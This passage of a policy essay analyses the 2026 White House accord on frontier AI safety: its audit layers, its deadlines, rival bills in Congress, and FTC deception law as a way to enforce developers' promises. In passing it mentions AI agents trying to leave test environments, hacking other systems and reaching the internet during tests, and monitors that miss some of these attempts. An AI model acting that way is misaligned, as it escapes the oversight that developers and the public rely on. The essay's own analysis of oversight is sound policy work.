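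This is a good reason to delay telling the public, but not to delay telling the owner, who can't repair a flaw without knowing about it. In the Medicare case, it could justify silence between 10 September and the repair. It doesn't explain the previous 29 days, when secrecy left the portal exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. OpenAI needed some time to check its facts, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

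The argument also covers only some kinds of information. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of incidents, the dates on which they happened, or when the company notified the victims. OpenAI could publish these facts in a regular list and describe each case only after the repair. METR gives intellectual property as the reason for some of the redactions in its report. A company may have a legitimate commercial interest in keeping its training methods from competitors, but an official who weighs that interest against the public's need to know should not mistake it for a security risk.

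## The White House accord of 2026 and the use of consumer law to enforce promises

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on the safety of frontier models. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, and an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. However, a company that advertises a promise to its customers and then breaks it may violate an older law against deceptive business practices. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, confirmed an investigation of AI developers.

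### Four layers on one page

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes them at length:

1. The company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models don't break into other systems.
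2. An internal team checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord doesn't define "as intended", so the company's own intentions may be the only measure. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 60 of 100 attempts by its agents to leave a test environment, and it does catch 60. The auditor can truthfully report that the monitor is operating as intended, although 40 attempts succeeded.

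The first layer does respond to the incidents of that summer. It covers training, while the 2023 commitments mostly concerned models close to release, and it mentions models that hack into other systems. But unlike the signatories in Seoul, the six companies didn't promise to hold back a dangerous model. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring didn't work, the company would have to fix it, but it would have no deadline and could release its next model in the meantime.

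Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord also has no penalty and no named supervisor. Trump talked separately about a committee of roughly ten people to oversee the sector, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of officials from several agencies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its tasks as coordinating federal policy and reporting within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, but does not include checking whether the companies keep their word.

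### How the accord does on the four tests

The accord is precise about what companies must have in place but vague about how well it must work. People could more easily agree on whether a company has a board committee for AI safety than on whether its controls are "robust".

Including an outside auditor goes further than most earlier pledges did. But the auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing them, so the public might learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

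A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and the president's anger. The president can punish it informally, for example by giving government contracts to its rivals. This is a poor substitute for a formal penalty, because he may ignore a serious breach by a company he favors or punish one he dislikes even if it has kept all its promises.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated standards and best practices. This should help them keep up with new models, but the accord gives nobody else a say in whether the new standards are stricter or weaker.

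### The dates set in December

The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met company representatives to discuss how to carry out the accord. The White House then announced the dates below, which CNA and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) report.

| Deadline | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" to do it |
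| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process and timetable for the internal controls | The companies "agreed" to do it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The companies "committed" to it |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to do it |

The weakest wording applies to what looks like the easiest step, since a committee can meet in an afternoon and the companies schedule their own board meetings. The wording may be weak because an independent committee needs independent members, and a company dominated by one person may take longer to find them. But the companies could have allowed for that delay by promising a later date.

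A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve, because the auditor's first report has no due date. The minimum standards are due a month later, so an auditor who starts in December has no agreed minimum to check against. She could spend the month helping to write one, but she would later have to judge controls that she had helped to design.

According to Folha de Pernambuco, the companies will coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, and they stressed the importance of developing audit standards. A common standard, unlike separate internal ones, would let readers compare companies' results. But an association of developers would be writing the test for its own members. Competitors that agree on common rules may also face antitrust challenges. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* lists an antitrust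 waiver for safety standards among the proposals before Congress.

### What an auditor needs

The four layers resemble the system American law has used for listed companies' accounts since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Managers must maintain controls over financial reporting, an outside auditor examines those controls at the larger companies, and the auditor answers to a committee of independent directors. But financial auditors also apply detailed accounting standards and publish their opinion, and a public oversight board inspects their work. The accord copies the structure inside the company but lacks most of these external safeguards.

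Without a standard, an auditor can only say whether the company did what it meant to do. The companies asked for audit standards in December, which implied that the existing ones were not good enough.

An auditor also needs access to a large number of agent runs. Suppose that a company's monitor misses something serious in 1 out of every 1,000 runs. An auditor who examines 300 runs chosen at random has only about a 26% chance of finding a miss. She would need to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. If the company's agents carry out a billion runs, the monitor would miss something serious in about a million of them, so finding no misses in a sample of 300 would provide little assurance.

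The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks the runs. If the company picks them, as OpenAI at first did for METR, the auditor can't infer much about the other runs. None of the four layers specifies what the auditor may see.

It is harder to keep an auditor independent when the client chooses and pays her. The accord requires an "independent" auditor without defining the word, whereas California's new audit law at least rules out some conflicts of interest. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier models, would go further by letting an official in the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If the department could also withdraw a licence, a lenient auditor would risk losing all her clients, which should matter more to her than pleasing one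 of them.

Finally, the report has to go to somebody with power. The accord sends it to a committee of the company's own board. The directors can be effective if they are willing to overrule a chief executive who wants to release a product, but otherwise a private report may achieve as little as INPO's first criticisms of Peach Bottom did.

### Did the accord take the place of a law?

Several proposals in Congress would have given the government a role in the checking. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) covers Senator Mark Warner's bill. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill, which Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes as it stood in mid-September.

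| Proposal | Who checks the developer | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor whom the company hires | The company fixes the problem itself |
| Warner's bill | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with access to models 45 days before release | The board's standards are enforceable |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Government auditors, at the commerce secretary's request | The government may block a release, possibly with a role for the courts |
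| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations with a government licence | Suspension of development, and civil or criminal penalties for defying it |

On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a request that a single objection defeats. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the differing state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. None of the objections Roll Call reported concerned the accord, which the White House released later that day.

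Other obstacles also predated the accord. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that morning that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. The House was in recess until after the election, so it couldn't have passed Warner's bill soon even if the Senate had agreed. Trump had suggested two weeks earlier that he wouldn't sign new AI rules.

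The accord almost certainly didn't stop a law on 29 September, because no bill was close to passing, but it may have had a less direct effect. The White House had said in mid-September that it was working on a framework for AI, so some senators may have been waiting for that. Politicians who don't want a law also find it easier to say so when they can point to an alternative. After lunch with the executives, House Speaker Mike Johnson talked about the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of review, and did not commit to any legislation.

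The accord also includes a voluntary version of one of the more popular proposals, outside audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo named audits and disclosure as ideas that both large developers and safety advocates already supported. If voters hear that the companies have hired auditors, they may see a bill requiring audits as less urgent.

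But the accord could also help such a bill. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, and that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required it. A company that signed that would have trouble arguing that compulsory audits are impossible. In September Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December. The bill was still unfinished in late November, though it isn't clear that the accord contributed to the delay.

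### The argument over self-policing

Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

Trump's allies had better arguments. Johnson said the United States would lose its race with China if Congress hurried to regulate AI. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told companies that wanted to be careful to do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Trump also said existing law gives the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

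Sacks is right about precautions that cost a company little, but he doesn't answer the problem in the two-firm example, where a company that stops falls behind a rival that continues.

The argument about China is stronger against Warner's bill than against a law that required only the four layers. The bill would require developers to give the government a model at least 45 days before release, which is a long time when new models appear every few months. The companies say they will adopt the four layers anyway, so requiring them by law could hardly slow the companies down.

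Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would restrain themselves instead of maximizing their value. The question is fair, but a listing also gives companies a reason to be careful, since securities law punishes false statements to investors. Some Republicans also wanted more than the accord. Senator Josh Hawley called for compulsory testing before release on national security grounds. Senator Thom Tillis doubted that one meeting could solve the problem but thought it might start a process leading to some form of certification.

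Amodei signed for Anthropic and still said that AI carries "very real risks" and that people were still discussing how to address them.

### How a broken promise can become deception

The tools that Trump mentioned include the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions about the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

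Consumer law can apply to a promise that a company never had to make. Privacy policies are the best precedent. In the late 1990s most American websites had no general legal duty to publish one, but the FTC took action against companies that published a policy and didn't follow it.

In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely advertising end-to-end encryption, which should have kept even Zoom from reading its users' calls. The agency said Zoom held keys that could have given it access, and Zoom settled the case. "End-to-end encryption" has a technical meaning, so an engineer could check the claim against the product. If Zoom had said only that it took security seriously, the FTC would have found it much harder to show that the claim was false.

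The two companies in the first section differ in the same way. To show that Company A had released a model with "unacceptable risks", the FTC would first have to decide which risks are acceptable. If Company B gave its laboratory 12 days and continued to advertise 30, the FTC could prove its case with two dates.

Under the accord, a company that announces in January that it has hired an external auditor is making a factual claim that the FTC could check from the contract alone. A claim that the company's controls are "robust" is closer to ordinary sales talk, which the law mostly tolerates, but it could still be deceptive if the company had test results that plainly contradicted it.

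A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because a company may sincerely plan to hire an auditor by 31 December and then fail to find one. The FTC would have a better case if the company had never made any plans, or if it kept advertising the promise after giving it up. Openly replacing a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, is much harder to call deceptive, at least toward customers who arrive after the change.

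The companies could also argue that they made the accord with a president, not with their customers. But they wrote in it that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which makes it easier to argue that they wanted to influence buyers. This would be even easier to argue if a company repeated the promise in its sales material. The FTC usually presumes that specific, express claims matter to customers.

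However, deception law protects only people whom a statement misleads, and the victim of a cyberattack by an AI agent may never have read the developer's promises or bought its products. The FTC's separate power over unfair practices might cover some of these attacks, but the agency would then have to show substantial harm, which is harder than comparing a promise with a contract.

### What the FTC can order

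A successful case usually ends in an order that forbids the company to repeat the misleading claim, often for 20 years, and the order can also require new precautions. Zoom paid no fine, but it had to let an independent assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, examine its security programme every two years. A similar order against an AI developer would provide some of what the accord's auditors lack, above all an outside authority that could object to a poor choice of auditor.

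The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021 it has found it harder to recover customers' money. But a company that breaks an existing order faces a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. If a court counted each day as one violation, a 90-day breach would cost about $4.5 million, which a large developer would barely notice. The total can be far higher when there are many violations. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order.

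The first case against a company is therefore mostly a warning, and the serious penalty comes with the second. That may work for privacy, where companies repeat the same conduct for years, but it is less reassuring for AI, where the first broken promise could cause a catastrophe.

### The investigation and the states' lawsuit

When the FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September, the accord was a day old and had no deadlines, so the agency is very unlikely to have been investigating a breach of it. It was more likely investigating the companies' older safety claims. In October the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency can use such demands to obtain written answers and internal documents, including records that no company would publish voluntarily.

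An FTC investigation or demand for documents doesn't show that the company did anything wrong, and the agency closes many inquiries without bringing a case.

Eight state attorneys general have also filed a lawsuit, though a court still has to test their allegations. Many state consumer laws against deception allow fines for a first violation, so states can sometimes do more than the FTC at this stage. State officials also don't owe their jobs to the president, who appoints the FTC's commissioners and signed the accord with two of the companies under investigation.

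Reuters reported in September that the Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, but the larger package it belongs to would leave general consumer protection laws in force, according to Saxena. If Congress passed the package in that form, consumer law could become the main way for states to enforce developers' promises.

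### Do such cases make companies less candid?

A company can avoid a deception case by doing what it says, saying less, or hiding what it does. Suppose a developer has told customers that its agents can't reach the internet during tests, and then discovers that they did so 20 times. If it discloses this, it expects lawsuits to cost $10 million. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, and the lawsuits would then cost $30 million. Silence costs $6 million on average, which is less than disclosure.

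The authorities can change this by treating concealment more harshly. If a hidden breach cost $60 million, silence would cost $12 million on average, and the company would do better to publish. Reducing the cost of an honest admission from $10 million to $5 million would also make disclosure cheaper than silence.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by never searching its records. This is risky under deception law, because the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that says, without checking, that its agents stayed inside their test environment could be breaking the law even if it believes the claim. A system card that leaves out an alarming test may also be deceptive, even if every sentence in it is true.

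Candid qualifications, however, protect a company. If it writes that its auditor examined only the cybersecurity controls and saw only records that the company selected, no reasonable customer can claim to have expected more. The law mainly discourages companies from making claims more confidently than the evidence warrants. Unfortunately, as with SB 53, a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less.

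The Environmental Protection Agency has faced the same problem with pollution. Since 1995 it has reduced penalties, and sometimes waived most of them, for companies that find a violation through their own checks, report it promptly before an inspector finds it, and correct it. Before settling their first cases, the FTC and the states could announce a similar policy for AI developers, so that a company deciding whether to search its old records would know how enforcers would treat an early admission.
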